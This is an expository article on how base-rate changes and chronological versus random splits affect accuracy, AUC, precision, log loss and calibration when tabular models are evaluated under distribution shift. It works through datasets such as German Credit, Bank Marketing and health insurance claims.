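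The group shares for German Credit are unreliable too. In the column for sex and marital status, one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Researchers who followed the old documentation treated each code as belonging to one sex, but nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column, so the seven "women" in the shifted part may include single men.

German Credit's base rate also differs from the bank's own, because whoever compiled the dataset heavily oversampled bad loans to reach 700 good and 300 bad. This affects how large the base-rate change looks. The training part has 667 good loans and 296 bad ones, and the shifted part has 33 and 4. If 95% of the bank's loans were really good (the true figure is unknown), restoring that proportion would multiply the ratio of good to bad loans by about eight in both parts. The base rates would then be about 94.8% and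 98.5%, a difference of less than 4 points instead of 19.9. The ratio of good to bad loans would still be 3.7 times as high in the shifted part as in the training part.

In the medical data, the definition of the outcome keeps the base rate nearly constant. The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) recruits a new panel of Americans each year and interviews them over two years. The task comes from Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*. They ask whether a person is in the top tenth of their own panel for spending in the second year. About a tenth of every panel must be positive, whatever happens to medical costs. (The 9% in the earlier panel may be due to survey weights, which count some people more heavily than others.)

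The spending cut-off for the top tenth fell from about $15,000 in the panel that began in 2014 to $13,600 in the one that began in 2015. A person who spent $14,000 would therefore count as a "no" in the training part and a "yes" in the shifted part. If the researchers had used $15,000 for both, the base rate in the shifted part would have been lower. Readers therefore can't tell from the one-point change in the table whether medical spending went up or down.

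The Africa data come from several surveys carried out between 2016 and 2018, according to Zindi's *Financial Inclusion in Africa*, the page of the data science competition that released the table. This weakens one of the usual reasons for splitting a single table, which is that both parts come from the same survey. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* leaves out the year column because the country already determines it. A difference between Uganda and another country could therefore also reflect a different survey or year.

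The Mexican split is easier to interpret. Its data come from a 2016 household survey that *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) turned into a prediction task, with 183 features of each household and an outcome based on the country's official poverty line. The base rates are close, at 34.9% in the cities and 36.6% in the countryside, and so are the shares of young families. From these figures alone, a reader might expect a model to transfer easily.

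### Small groups in the shifted part

The base rate of German Credit's shifted part is a rough estimate because it comes from only 37 people, 33 of whom have good credit. One more default would have lowered it by 2.7 points. A 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 75% to 96%. Even the lower end is about six points above the training part's 69.3%, so it is fairly certain that the shifted part has a higher rate, but unclear how much higher.

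The figures by sex would be uninformative even if the sex column were right. The published rates are consistent with 28 good borrowers out of 30 men and 5 out of 7 women, which leaves two bad borrowers in each group. The 95% interval for the share of good borrowers among women runs from about 36% to 92%. A false positive rate for either sex would depend on two people, so it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

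Bank Marketing has a small group inside a much larger shifted part. People under 25 make up 2% of its 4,790 records. The published rates imply that there are about 96 of them, of whom 55 took out a deposit. The standard error of this 57.3% rate is

√(0.573 × 0.427 / 96) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 47% to 67%. In the training part, the rate for this age group is 18.75%, based on about 770 people, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The rise is far too large to be chance, though it could plausibly be anything from 28 to 49 points. A model's true positive rate for young customers would rest on the 55 who took out a deposit, and its true negative rate on the other 41.

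Rare outcomes cause the same problem in larger groups. Uganda has 2,101 records, but only about 181 of these people have a bank account, about 84 men and 97 women. The difference between their true positive rates would have a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. By contrast, the mortgage data include almost 14,000 Black applicants in the Northeast alone. With so many records, even the change in the overall approval rate from 93.6% to 93.8% is probably not due to chance alone, although it is too small to matter.

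### The drops in accuracy

Singh and colleagues trained four types of model on each dataset. Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees, logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the training part into fifths, training on four and testing on the remaining one, and repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. They also tested each of the five resulting models on the whole shifted part. Besides accuracy, they measured balanced accuracy, with an unusual formula, and disparate impact, which also worsened under shift.

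The standard errors come from the spread of the five scores. For the shifted part, this spread leaves out an important source of uncertainty, because all five models are tested on the same records. In German Credit, five models could score similarly on 37 people, and those scores could still be a poor estimate of how well the models would do on another 37.

Accuracy tended to fall in the shifted parts, by 10 to 15% for some models on the Mexico, Africa and Bank data. Gradient boosting usually changed much less than the other models. Singh and colleagues show individual scores only in charts, and their text doesn't specify whether "10-15%" means percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, a proportional drop of 10 to 15% would be 9 to 13.5 percentage points.

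These three datasets look alike in the summary but differ in the last column of the table. In the Bank data, the majority-class predictor loses 8.5 points. A model that correctly identifies some of the customers who take out a deposit would lose less from the same change in the base rate, so that change alone could account for at most 8.5 points. That is 57% to 85% of a drop of 10 to 15 points, so the models may have performed much better on the later months than their accuracy suggests.

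In the Mexican data, the change in base rate can explain very little of the loss, since it lowers the majority-class predictor's score by only 1.7 points. Even if the 10% drop is relative rather than in percentage points, 10% of the 65% that the majority-class predictor scores in the cities is 6.5 points. Most of the loss must have another cause. Signs of poverty in a city, such as the type of housing or the lack of certain appliances, may be ordinary in the countryside, or rural households may be harder to classify. The similar base rates don't show which explanation is right.

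The accuracy drop in the Africa data is the most striking, because the base-rate change should have helped. A rule that answers "no account" for everyone is right for 85.4% of people in the three training countries and 91.4% in Uganda. A model whose accuracy fell by 10%, whether in percentage points or relative to its original accuracy, can't have scored more than 90% in Uganda, even if it was perfect in the training countries. Every model with a drop of that size therefore did worse in Uganda than the "no account" rule.

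Only 8.6% of Ugandans in the data have an account, so a model that missed all of them but made no other mistakes would still be 91.4% accurate. A model that scores lower must have predicted accounts for people who don't have one. This could easily happen if its training data included Kenya, where accounts are much more common. Without the country column, the model would treat a Ugandan like similar people across the three training countries. Keeping the column wouldn't reliably help, because no training record comes from Uganda. Singh and colleagues don't mention whether they removed it.

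Adult and German Credit have no reported large drop, but the majority-class predictor gains 6.0 points in Adult and 19.9 points in German Credit, as the last column of the table shows. A model with steady accuracy therefore does worse relative to that predictor after the split. For example, an income model that scored 85% on both parts of Adult would be 10.3 points better than the majority-class predictor for people born in the United States and only 4.3 points better for everyone else.

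## What does a split by month or year measure?

Researchers split tables by time in three ways. They train on everything before a certain date and test on everything after it, compare one year with another, or hold out certain calendar months, as Singh and colleagues did with the September to December calls in Bank Marketing. Only the first split imitates deployment, where a model learns from past records and predicts later ones. Comparing two years measures how much a population and its outcomes changed, but researchers choose how far apart the years are and can train on the later year and test on the earlier one. Holding out calendar months tests whether patterns from some seasons hold in others. If the table covers several years, some training records will also be later than some test records.

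### Bank Marketing's contact month

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing*, the 41,188 calls in the fuller public version of the data run from May 2008 to November 2010. Holding out September to December of each year divides this span into six alternating training and test periods.

| Period | Part |
|---|---|
| May to August 2008 | Training |
| September to December 2008 | Shifted |
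| January to August 2009 | Training |
| September to December 2009 | Shifted |
| January to August 2010 | Training |
| September to November 2010 | Shifted |

A model tested on calls from autumn 2008 has therefore learned from calls in 2009 and 2010, which the bank could not have had at the time. The shifted part also combines three autumns, the first at the height of the global financial crisis. If a model does badly there, the shift gap doesn't show whether the season or the crisis was responsible.

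The rise in the base rate, from 11.3% to 19.8%, probably comes from a few quiet months. In O'Reilly's *Month distribution*, part of a programming tutorial that uses these data, the highest subscription rates are in months with few records, such as December, March, October and September. Three of these four months are in the shifted part. Suppose that customers subscribed at a rate of 45% in those three months and at the training part's rate in November. The three quiet months would then need to supply only a quarter of the shifted part's calls, about 1,200, to produce almost the whole rise:

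0.75 × 11.3% + 0.25 × 45% = 19.7%

March stays in the training part, but its few calls have little weight among 25,698 records.

Quiet months may have high rates because they have a different mix of calls. The dataset's original paper, *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014), explains that bank staff phoned customers from a list, but also offered the deposit to customers who phoned the bank about something else. Customers who phoned the bank were much more likely to accept, and they might make up more of the calls in a month without a large campaign. The month of last contact also depends partly on the customer, because the bank needed more than one call to get an answer in 63.8% of cases. If either explanation is right, the split compares different kinds of contact as well as different times of year.

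### The same bank, tested on the future

Moro and colleagues had data on 52,944 calls the bank made up to June 2013, more than the public file contains. They developed their models on the 51,651 calls from roughly the first four years, up to June 2012, and tested them on the 1,293 calls from the final year. About 12% of the earlier calls succeeded, and the published counts of right and wrong predictions imply that about 40% of the later ones did.

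A base-rate change this large makes accuracy hard to interpret. The best model, a neural network, classified about 75% of the final year's calls correctly. Always answering "no" would have been right for only about 60% of those calls, so the network was well ahead of this majority-class baseline. The same baseline would have scored 88% on the earlier calls, and comparing the network with that figure would make it look poor.

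Moro and colleagues mainly used another score, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC fell from 0.929 on a random third of the earlier calls to 0.794 on the final year, even though the researchers retrained the network after every ten calls, using the latest 20,000. They attribute some of the fall to having chosen the features and settings that worked best on the earlier calls, so the difference overstates the effect of time.

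The models' ranking also changed. On the random third, logistic regression came second of four with 0.900, and a decision tree came last with 0.833. On the final year, the tree scored 0.757 and logistic regression came last with 0.715. A bank using the random test to choose between these two simple models would have picked logistic regression, which did worse on the final year.

Customers' behaviour may have changed too. The network predicted a higher chance of subscribing when Euribor, a benchmark interest rate for lending between European banks, was low. This is surprising because deposits usually pay less when Euribor is low. Moro and colleagues cite research which found that people saved slightly more when rates were higher before 2008, and that this relation reversed during the crisis, perhaps because people saved more when they feared a recession. If so, a model trained on data from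 before 2008 and tested on later calls would have been exposed to a conditional shift, as well as any change in who was called.

### Eight tables with chronological splits

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) compared random and chronological splits on eight tables. They had first examined 100 benchmark datasets for tabular models. At least 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

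Four of the eight tables come from public competitions to predict Moscow property prices, whether shoppers redeem an offer, whether customers buy home insurance, and whether borrowers default. The other four come from a large technology company and concern restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, driving times and temperatures. Three of the eight tasks have yes-or-no outcomes. The other five predict a number, so the equivalent of a base-rate change is a change in that number's distribution. Outcomes differed more between the training and test data under chronological splits than under random ones.

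The researchers then shuffled the records and split them again into parts of the same size. The table shows how much better or worse each model was than a plain neural network, on average across the eight tasks.

| Model | Chronological split | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | +0.91% | +2.02% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | +0.67% | +0.28% |
| MLP-PLR (a network that encodes numbers in a richer form) | +0.61% | +0.47% |
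| Plain network with longer, augmented training | −1.98% | −0.47% |
| TabR (a network that looks up similar training records) | −2.78% | +0.60% |

XGBoost loses more than half its lead under a chronological split, and TabR drops from slightly better than the plain network to clearly worse. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may use information that leaks across a random split. Most of TabR's change comes from the weather task. A random split of weather records can put neighbouring hours in the training and test sets, so a model that looks up similar records may find one from almost the same moment, which it would not have when forecasting tomorrow's weather.

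A model can perform better on later data. In the loan data, which run into 2020, the error rate fell in later months even though the networks in an ensemble disagreed more, and the researchers treat such disagreement as a sign of shift. They point out that outcomes can become easier to predict, and that a model trained on the later months might have done better still. A falling default rate could also lower the error rate, because a model that rarely predicts default makes fewer errors when fewer people default.

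### Which past records to train on

Even when the test set comes from a later period, researchers still have to decide how to use the earlier records. Rubachev and colleagues trained on the oldest of these and used the newest for validation, which is where they chose a model's settings and decided when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, identify two problems with this split.

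The score on a split by month or year depends partly on training lag, the gap between the last training record and the first test record. With the same validation and test records, training on data right up to the test period improved three neural networks by an average of 1.62%. The score also depends on validation bias, which arises when the validation records are closer in time to the training data than the test records are. Tuning then selects settings suited to a smaller change than the model will face in testing. Making the validation and test records more similar in their distance from the training data improved the networks by 0.59%.

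Cai and Ye therefore recommend training on the newest records and validating on the oldest. Across 11 models, this improved results by an average of 2.18% over the original split. Choosing the validation records at random gave nearly the same improvement, 2.17%, but made the results much less stable. Their standard deviation rose by 153.8%, compared with 16.7% for the recommended split. The test records were always later than all the others, so these results don't support choosing test sets at random.

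A drop on future data may therefore come partly from leaving out the most recent records, which a firm would normally use. Training on recent records also tends to bring the base rate in the training data closer to that of the test period. Some of the 1.62% may come from this closer base rate, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of changes in the relation between features and outcome.

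Adding the date as a feature can help or hurt, depending on how it is encoded. When Cai and Ye gave three networks the year, month, day, hour, minute and second as separate numbers, performance fell by 0.39% on average. An encoding that represents yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles, with an optional trend, raised it by 0.54%.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, a follow-up from December, go further. They argue that the meaning of a feature can change while its value stays the same. A salary that counted as high ten years ago may be average today. Their method learns from the date how to adjust each feature x:

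adjusted x = γ · T(x; λ) + β

T is a function that changes how skewed the feature's distribution is, and λ controls by how much. γ scales the result, and β shifts it. λ, γ and β all depend on the date, so a network can learn one rule for "high salary" and apply it in different years.

The researchers also applied such adjustments inside the network and to its final output. Using all three improved a plain network by 2.09% on the TabReD tasks, compared with 1.83% for adjusting only the input features and 1.02% for adjusting only the output. Adjusting the output can raise or lower every prediction for a given date, so it can partly correct for a changed base rate without new information about individual features. With the method added, an ensemble network called TabM had the best average rank of all the models, 3.50, ahead of the tree-based CatBoost at 4.375. The method has to infer future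 adjustments from past dates, so it suits trends and seasons better than sudden changes.

### When accuracy and AUC disagree

*Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares random and chronological splits for predicting whether US flights will arrive more than 15 minutes late, using 287,845 flights from 1 to 15 June 2024. The chronological split uses the earliest 60% of flights for training, the next 20% for validation, and the last 20%, or about three days, for testing.

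| Network | AUC, chronological | AUC, random | Accuracy, chronological | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.600 | 0.645 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| AutoInt | 0.623 | 0.671 | 0.708 | 0.724 |
| ResNet | 0.557 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.782 |
| FTTransformer | 0.562 | 0.623 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Tangos | 0.616 | 0.639 | 0.679 | 0.783 |
| TabulaRNN | 0.559 | 0.653 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| SAINT | 0.562 | 0.600 | 0.772 | 0.728 |

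All seven networks have a lower AUC on the chronological split, by 0.057 on average. Accuracy is lower for four of them, higher for SAINT and FTTransformer, and almost unchanged for MLP, the plain network. Someone who looked only at MLP's accuracy would conclude that the choice of split made almost no difference.

AUC and accuracy can disagree because AUC depends only on how well a model ranks late flights above punctual ones, while accuracy also depends on the base rate and on the cut-off above which the model predicts "late".

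The invented model was 88% accurate in both State A and State B, but it found a much smaller share of the positives in State B and would have a lower AUC there. If a model gives every record one of two scores, high or low, and answers "yes" for the high ones, its AUC is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. For the invented model, AUC falls from (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775 in State A to (0.30 + 0.944) / 2 = 0.622 in State B.

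The published scores don't show whether a change in the base rate also kept MLP's accuracy steady, because they don't include the share of late flights in each test set. Two other networks, TabulaRNN and SAINT, tie for the highest accuracy on the chronological split (0.772), although both rank flights poorly. This could happen if both predicted "on time" for nearly every flight.

Xu and colleagues attribute the higher AUC under random splits to leakage from the future. This is plausible, since a storm delays many flights on the same day, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. But the chronological test covers only about three days in one month. If those days were unusually hard to predict, that would explain part of the difference. Repeating the comparison over other two-week periods would show how typical the difference is.

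### Comparing one year with the next

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, compared successive years from 2015 to 2020 in 1,010 prediction tasks. Their data cover over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a medical procedure, and predicted whether each would occur within three months.

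They trained one model on the previous year and another on the current year and tested both on the current year, instead of measuring the shift gap. A task counted as shifted if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant. Because both models are tested on the same patients, a year doesn't count as a shift just because it is harder to predict.

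By this definition, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. The usual comparison, between a model's score in its own year and its score a year later, flagged 72 tasks. Only 37 tasks were on both lists. The usual comparison can miss a shift, as it did for colonoscopies in 2020. The share of patients who had one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019. That made the model look robust, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

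In 93.0% of the tasks, the researchers found at least one subgroup for which the newer model was better, and they confirmed these subgroups on held-out patients. They searched for patients on whom the old model did worse, and the search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup. So a doctor couldn't always tell in advance who belonged to such a subgroup, and 93.0% is not the share of predictions that go wrong for an ordinary group, such as women or the elderly.

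The base rate changed for several reasons, including a change in how laboratories coded results. Between 2017 and 2018, they switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, and results from the new formula had a different code. A patient with the same poor kidney function could therefore count as a positive in 2017 and a negative in 2018 for an outcome defined by the old code. When the researchers merged the six codes for this test into one outcome, its rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% across years, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 in 2018.

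Other changes were real but affected some patients much more than others. Hospital consultations fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019, and from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, which had stopped paying for such consultations. Nursing care rose from 0.35% to 0.89% in 2016, and from 16% to 55% among patients who had left a nursing facility in the past 30 days. Both overall changes were less than one percentage point, so they would barely affect the accuracy of a majority-class predictor, even though the rates in the most affected groups changed more than threefold.

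### Outcomes that arrive late

A chronological split can still give a model information that nobody would have had when training it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1 January to predict whether patients will need a procedure within three months. For a patient seen in mid-December, the hospital won't know the answer until mid-March. If researchers put all of last year's records in the training set, they use outcomes from this year. A realistic split would end the training set at the end of September and start the test set in January.

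When outcomes take a long time to be known, the training data has to end some time before the test period begins. The advice to train on data right up to the test period works for restaurant orders, whose cooking times are known within hours, but not for loans that may take a year to default. Moro and colleagues assumed that the bank knew the results of each group of ten calls before the next ten began, which may be optimistic for customers who asked the bank to call again.

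The base rate can also appear to change because some outcomes happen after the data end. Suppose 1.2% of patients need a procedure within three months, evenly spread over that time. If the data end one month after the last patients were seen, only 0.4% of those patients will appear as positives, and the base rate will seem to fall by two thirds. Ji and colleagues avoid this by including only patients whom they could observe for some time after the prediction. They also note that late outcomes make it hard to detect a shift while a model is in use, because a change in the base rate or in P(Y|X) can't be measured until the outcomes are known.

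### One-off shocks

Of the 98 shifted tasks in the insurance data, 62 were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Laboratory results account for 32 of the other 36, and some of those shifted because of changes in how results were recorded. A researcher who compared only 2019 with 2020 would conclude that medical models go out of date quickly, even though most lasted from one year to the next up to 2019. Researchers need to repeat a chronological test with several cut-off dates, because a single date can't show what is typical.

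The pandemic also changed what the recorded outcomes measured. Claims for common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure fell, but prescriptions for drugs that treat them rose. Ji and colleagues infer that the illnesses were as common as before and that patients were making fewer routine visits. A lower base rate for a diagnosis in 2020 therefore doesn't mean fewer people were ill.

Flight delays changed just as abruptly. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the average flight arrived 5.4 minutes late in 2019, 5.1 minutes early in 2020 and 6.9 minutes late in 2022. Training on records from such a period can make a model worse at predicting what follows. The researchers trained three models on March to August 2020 and again on July and August alone, then tested them on September and October. Dropping the first four months raised AUC by between 0.010 and 0.023, although it left less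 training data. Those months were both the most disrupted and the furthest from the test period, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the shock from the effect of using more recent flights.

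## How much can a change in the base rate move a score by itself?

Under strict label shift, the proportions of positives and negatives change, but the distribution of features within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Few real splits meet this condition exactly, but assuming it lets us calculate how far a change in the base rate alone moves a score.

A model's true positive rate (TPR) depends only on the features of the actual positives, and its true negative rate (TNR) only on those of the actual negatives. Strict label shift therefore leaves both rates unchanged. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proves that this holds at every cut-off.

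### Accuracy

Take N records with base rate p. They include pN positives, of which the model classifies TPR · pN correctly, and (1 − p)N negatives, of which it classifies TNR · (1 − p)N correctly. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

accuracy = p · TPR + (1 − p) · TNR

Accuracy is thus an average of the two rates, and the base rate sets the weights. If the base rate in the shifted part is p′ and both rates stay the same, subtracting the old accuracy from the new one leaves

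change in accuracy = (p′ − p) · (TPR − TNR)

In the Bank Marketing split by Singh and colleagues, p is 0.1133 and p′ is 0.1979. Imagine a model that finds 40% of the customers who take out a deposit and correctly rejects 97% of the others. Its accuracy in the two parts is

training part: 0.1133 × 0.40 + 0.8867 × 0.97 = 0.905

shifted part: 0.1979 × 0.40 + 0.8021 × 0.97 = 0.857

Accuracy falls by 4.8 points, although the model classifies each kind of customer as accurately as before. The model's advantage over the majority-class predictor grows from 1.9 to 5.5 points.

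A base-rate change lowers accuracy when it increases the share of the class that the model identifies less reliably. When positives are rare, that is usually the positive class, because a model with a 50% cut-off seldom predicts it. A rise in the base rate then lowers accuracy, and a fall raises it. The same invented model would gain 3.4 points of accuracy from the change in the African bank-account data, where the base rate fell from 14.6% to 8.6%. When positives are the large majority, as in the mortgage data, TPR usually exceeds TNR, so a rise in the base rate raises accuracy and a fall lowers it.

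The formula also implies that under strict label shift, accuracy can't change by more than the base rate does, because TPR and TNR both lie between 0 and 1. The majority-class predictor reaches this limit because its two rates are as far apart as possible. A model with equal rates has the same accuracy in both parts, but it isn't necessarily a good model. If both rates were 80%, its accuracy would be 80% in each part, lower in both than the accuracy of the model that lost 4.8 points.

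Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that TableShift's gaps can include this effect, along with those of changes in P(X) and P(Y|X).

Readers can also run the formula backwards when a study leaves out the base rate:

p = (accuracy − TNR) / (TPR − TNR)

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use this formula to check whether published scores are consistent with each other. Rounding makes the check less precise. With a reported accuracy of 0.83, a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, the base rate could be anything from 13% to 27%. If TPR and TNR are nearly equal, the base rate could be almost anything. Scores averaged over cross-validation folds also don't fit the formula exactly. In one constructed example, they imply a base rate of 21.3% when the true one is 20%.

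### The same change on other scores

Some scores need predicted probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. Suppose the invented model predicts a 63% chance of a deposit for every customer it classifies as positive and 7% for everyone else, and that both probabilities match the actual deposit rates in the training part.

| Score | Training part (base rate 11.33%) | Shifted part (base rate 19.79%) |
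|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.905 | 0.857 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Calibration: deposits among customers given 63% | 63% | 77% |
| Calibration: deposits among customers given 7% | 7% | 13% |

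Accuracy and log loss get worse, while precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve get better. Balanced accuracy and AUC don't change. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as fragile, improved or robust, depending on which score they chose.

*Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of TPR and TNR. Its weights are always one half, so the base rate has no influence.

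AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that a calibrated model's AUC also equals its average accuracy over many base rates, with the cut-off adjusted for each. The model's own scores determine how much weight each base rate gets. A bank that expects about 20% of customers to accept may not care about an average that also covers populations where 80% do.

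*Precision* is the share of positive predictions that are correct:

precision = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − TNR)]

When the base rate rises, the same model produces more true positives and fewer false positives, so precision rises. When Baygin and colleagues hold TPR at 0.80 and TNR at 0.90 and lower the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008, while accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900.

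Because label shift leaves TPR fixed, F1 moves in the same direction as precision. In the same calculation it falls from 0.842 to 0.016.

The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision as the cut-off moves down to take in more and more of the positives. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put it in a form that shows how it differs from AUC:

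AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − p) · average of [FPR(t) / S(t)]

Both averages run over the scores t that the model gives to actual positives. FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the cut-off at t, and S(t) is the share of all records that score above t. The base rate affects the second formula directly through (1 − p) and indirectly through S(t), because a population with more positives has more high scores.

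Baygin and colleagues started with 100 positives and 100 negatives, then copied the negatives until they outnumbered the positives 99 to 1. AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so that baseline also fell, from about 0.5 to about 0.01. In the Bank example, the baseline rises from 0.11 to 0.20, which makes the model's apparent improvement less impressive.

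The area under the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate even when the model's ranking ability stays the same, which is a drawback when comparing two parts with different base rates. Many researchers recommend it for rare outcomes, but McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that it is better than AUC for them. They show that it gives more weight to ranking mistakes among the highest-scored records, which suits some uses but not others, however rare the outcome is.

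*Log loss* penalizes a model by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Like accuracy, it is a weighted average:

log loss = p · L₁ + (1 − p) · L₀

L₁ is the average penalty among positives and L₀ is the average among negatives. Strict label shift leaves both fixed. For the invented model, L₁ is 1.75 and L₀ is 0.10, so replacing a negative with a positive raises the total. L₁ is higher because the model gives most positives only a 7% chance of being positive.

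A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates, so that 30% of the people given a 30% chance of a positive outcome have one. Label shift breaks calibration even in the best possible model. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two outcomes are equally common in the training data, but one makes up 80% of the new data. The best possible model for the training data gives wrong probabilities in the new data until someone corrects it.

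### The balanced accuracy that Singh and colleagues print

Balanced accuracy would be a natural way to take the base rate out of the comparison by Singh and colleagues, who report it for every dataset. But they define it as

½ · [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong positive predictions, and TN and FN the numbers of correct and wrong negative ones. This is the mean of precision and *negative predictive value*, the share of negative predictions that are correct, rather than the mean of TPR and TNR. Both parts of it depend on the base rate.

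In the Bank example, precision rises from 0.63 to 0.77 and negative predictive value falls from 0.93 to 0.87. The printed quantity rises from 0.78 to 0.82, although TPR and TNR haven't changed. It doesn't move in a consistent direction either, since the same model would be back at 0.77 at a base rate of 50%. The formula is undefined for a majority-class predictor that always predicts "no", because precision is then 0/0. As Baygin and colleagues point out, the software package scikit-learn reports such a precision as 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on a setting. The usual balanced accuracy of this predictor is 0.5.

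The printed formula may not be what the study's code computed. Singh and colleagues name the software toolkits they used for fairness, explanations and adversarial attacks, but they show no code. One of their results fits the usual definition of balanced accuracy better. Gradient boosting had the best accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, but was typically among the worst on balanced accuracy. A model that rarely predicts the rarer outcome could easily produce this pattern under the usual definition, because it misses many cases of that outcome. Its few predictions of that outcome would tend to be precise, so it would probably score higher under the printed formula. This is only weak evidence, and without seeing the code, readers can't rely on the balanced accuracy charts to remove the effect of base rates.

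### Correcting a predicted probability

When the new base rate is known, a simple correction restores calibration under strict label shift. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 35% corresponds to odds of 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. For a record with features x, Bayes' rule gives

P(yes|x) / P(no|x) = [P(x|yes) / P(x|no)] · [p / (1 − p)]

The first bracket compares how common these features are among positives and among negatives, and label shift doesn't change it. Only the second bracket, the base-rate odds, changes. So the new odds are the old odds multiplied by

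r = [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For the Bank data, r = 0.2467 / 0.1278 = 1.93. The correction raises a customer's predicted chance from 35% (odds of 0.54) to 51% (odds of 1.04), which changes the best guess from "no" to "yes". Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 34% without changing the probabilities gives the same decisions.

A model that keeps the 50% cut-off loses accuracy on everyone with a prediction between 34% and 50%. The loss is small at 35%, where "yes" is right only slightly more often than "no". Customers with a prediction of 45% now have a 61% chance of being a "yes", so the model's "no" is right for only 39% of them. If one customer in twenty had a prediction of 45%, keeping the old cut-off for them would lower overall accuracy by 1.1 points.

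The correction doesn't change the accuracy of the model that predicts only two probabilities. Its 63% becomes 77% and its 7% becomes 13%, so every decision stays the same. Log loss improves slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41, but doesn't return to 0.29, because an outcome with a base rate of 20% is harder to predict than one with a base rate of 11%. Predicting the correct base rate for every customer gives a log loss of 0.35 when that rate is 11% and 0.50 when it is 20%.

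In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) tested the correction on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each outcome and applied it to nine test sets with base rates from 10% to 90%. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

| Base rate in the test set | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with the true base rate |
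|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 92.0% |

Uncorrected accuracy shows no clear trend across the nine base rates, probably because a network trained on equal numbers of each outcome has a similar TPR and TNR, so changing their weights in the identity hardly changes the average. Judged only by its shift gap, this network would seem robust, even though the correction adds about four points of accuracy at base rates of 10% and 90%. The test favours the correction because Saerens and colleagues changed only the proportions of the outcomes. Their version for estimating an unknown base rate came close to these results.

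A fixed cut-off can also distort comparisons between models. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models for plausible regression coefficients and trained logistic regressions that stayed close to them. In one task, they trained on patients aged 29 or under and tested on older ones, so the share with diabetes rose from 21.2% to 49.5%. At a cut-off of 50%, the new method beat ordinary logistic regression by 0.089 in F1, with a 95% interval well above zero. They then set each model's cut-off using only the training data. With its new cut-off of 25%, ordinary logistic regression gained 0.166 in F1, and the new method's advantage disappeared.

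The change in base rate, to which Langseth and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage, probably explains only part of it. The cut-off of 25% came from training data with the old base rate, so it would have given a better F1 than 50% even without a shift. F1 ignores true negatives, which tends to favour low cut-offs. However, 25% happens to be close to the 22% cut-off that the odds correction would give for this change in base rate.

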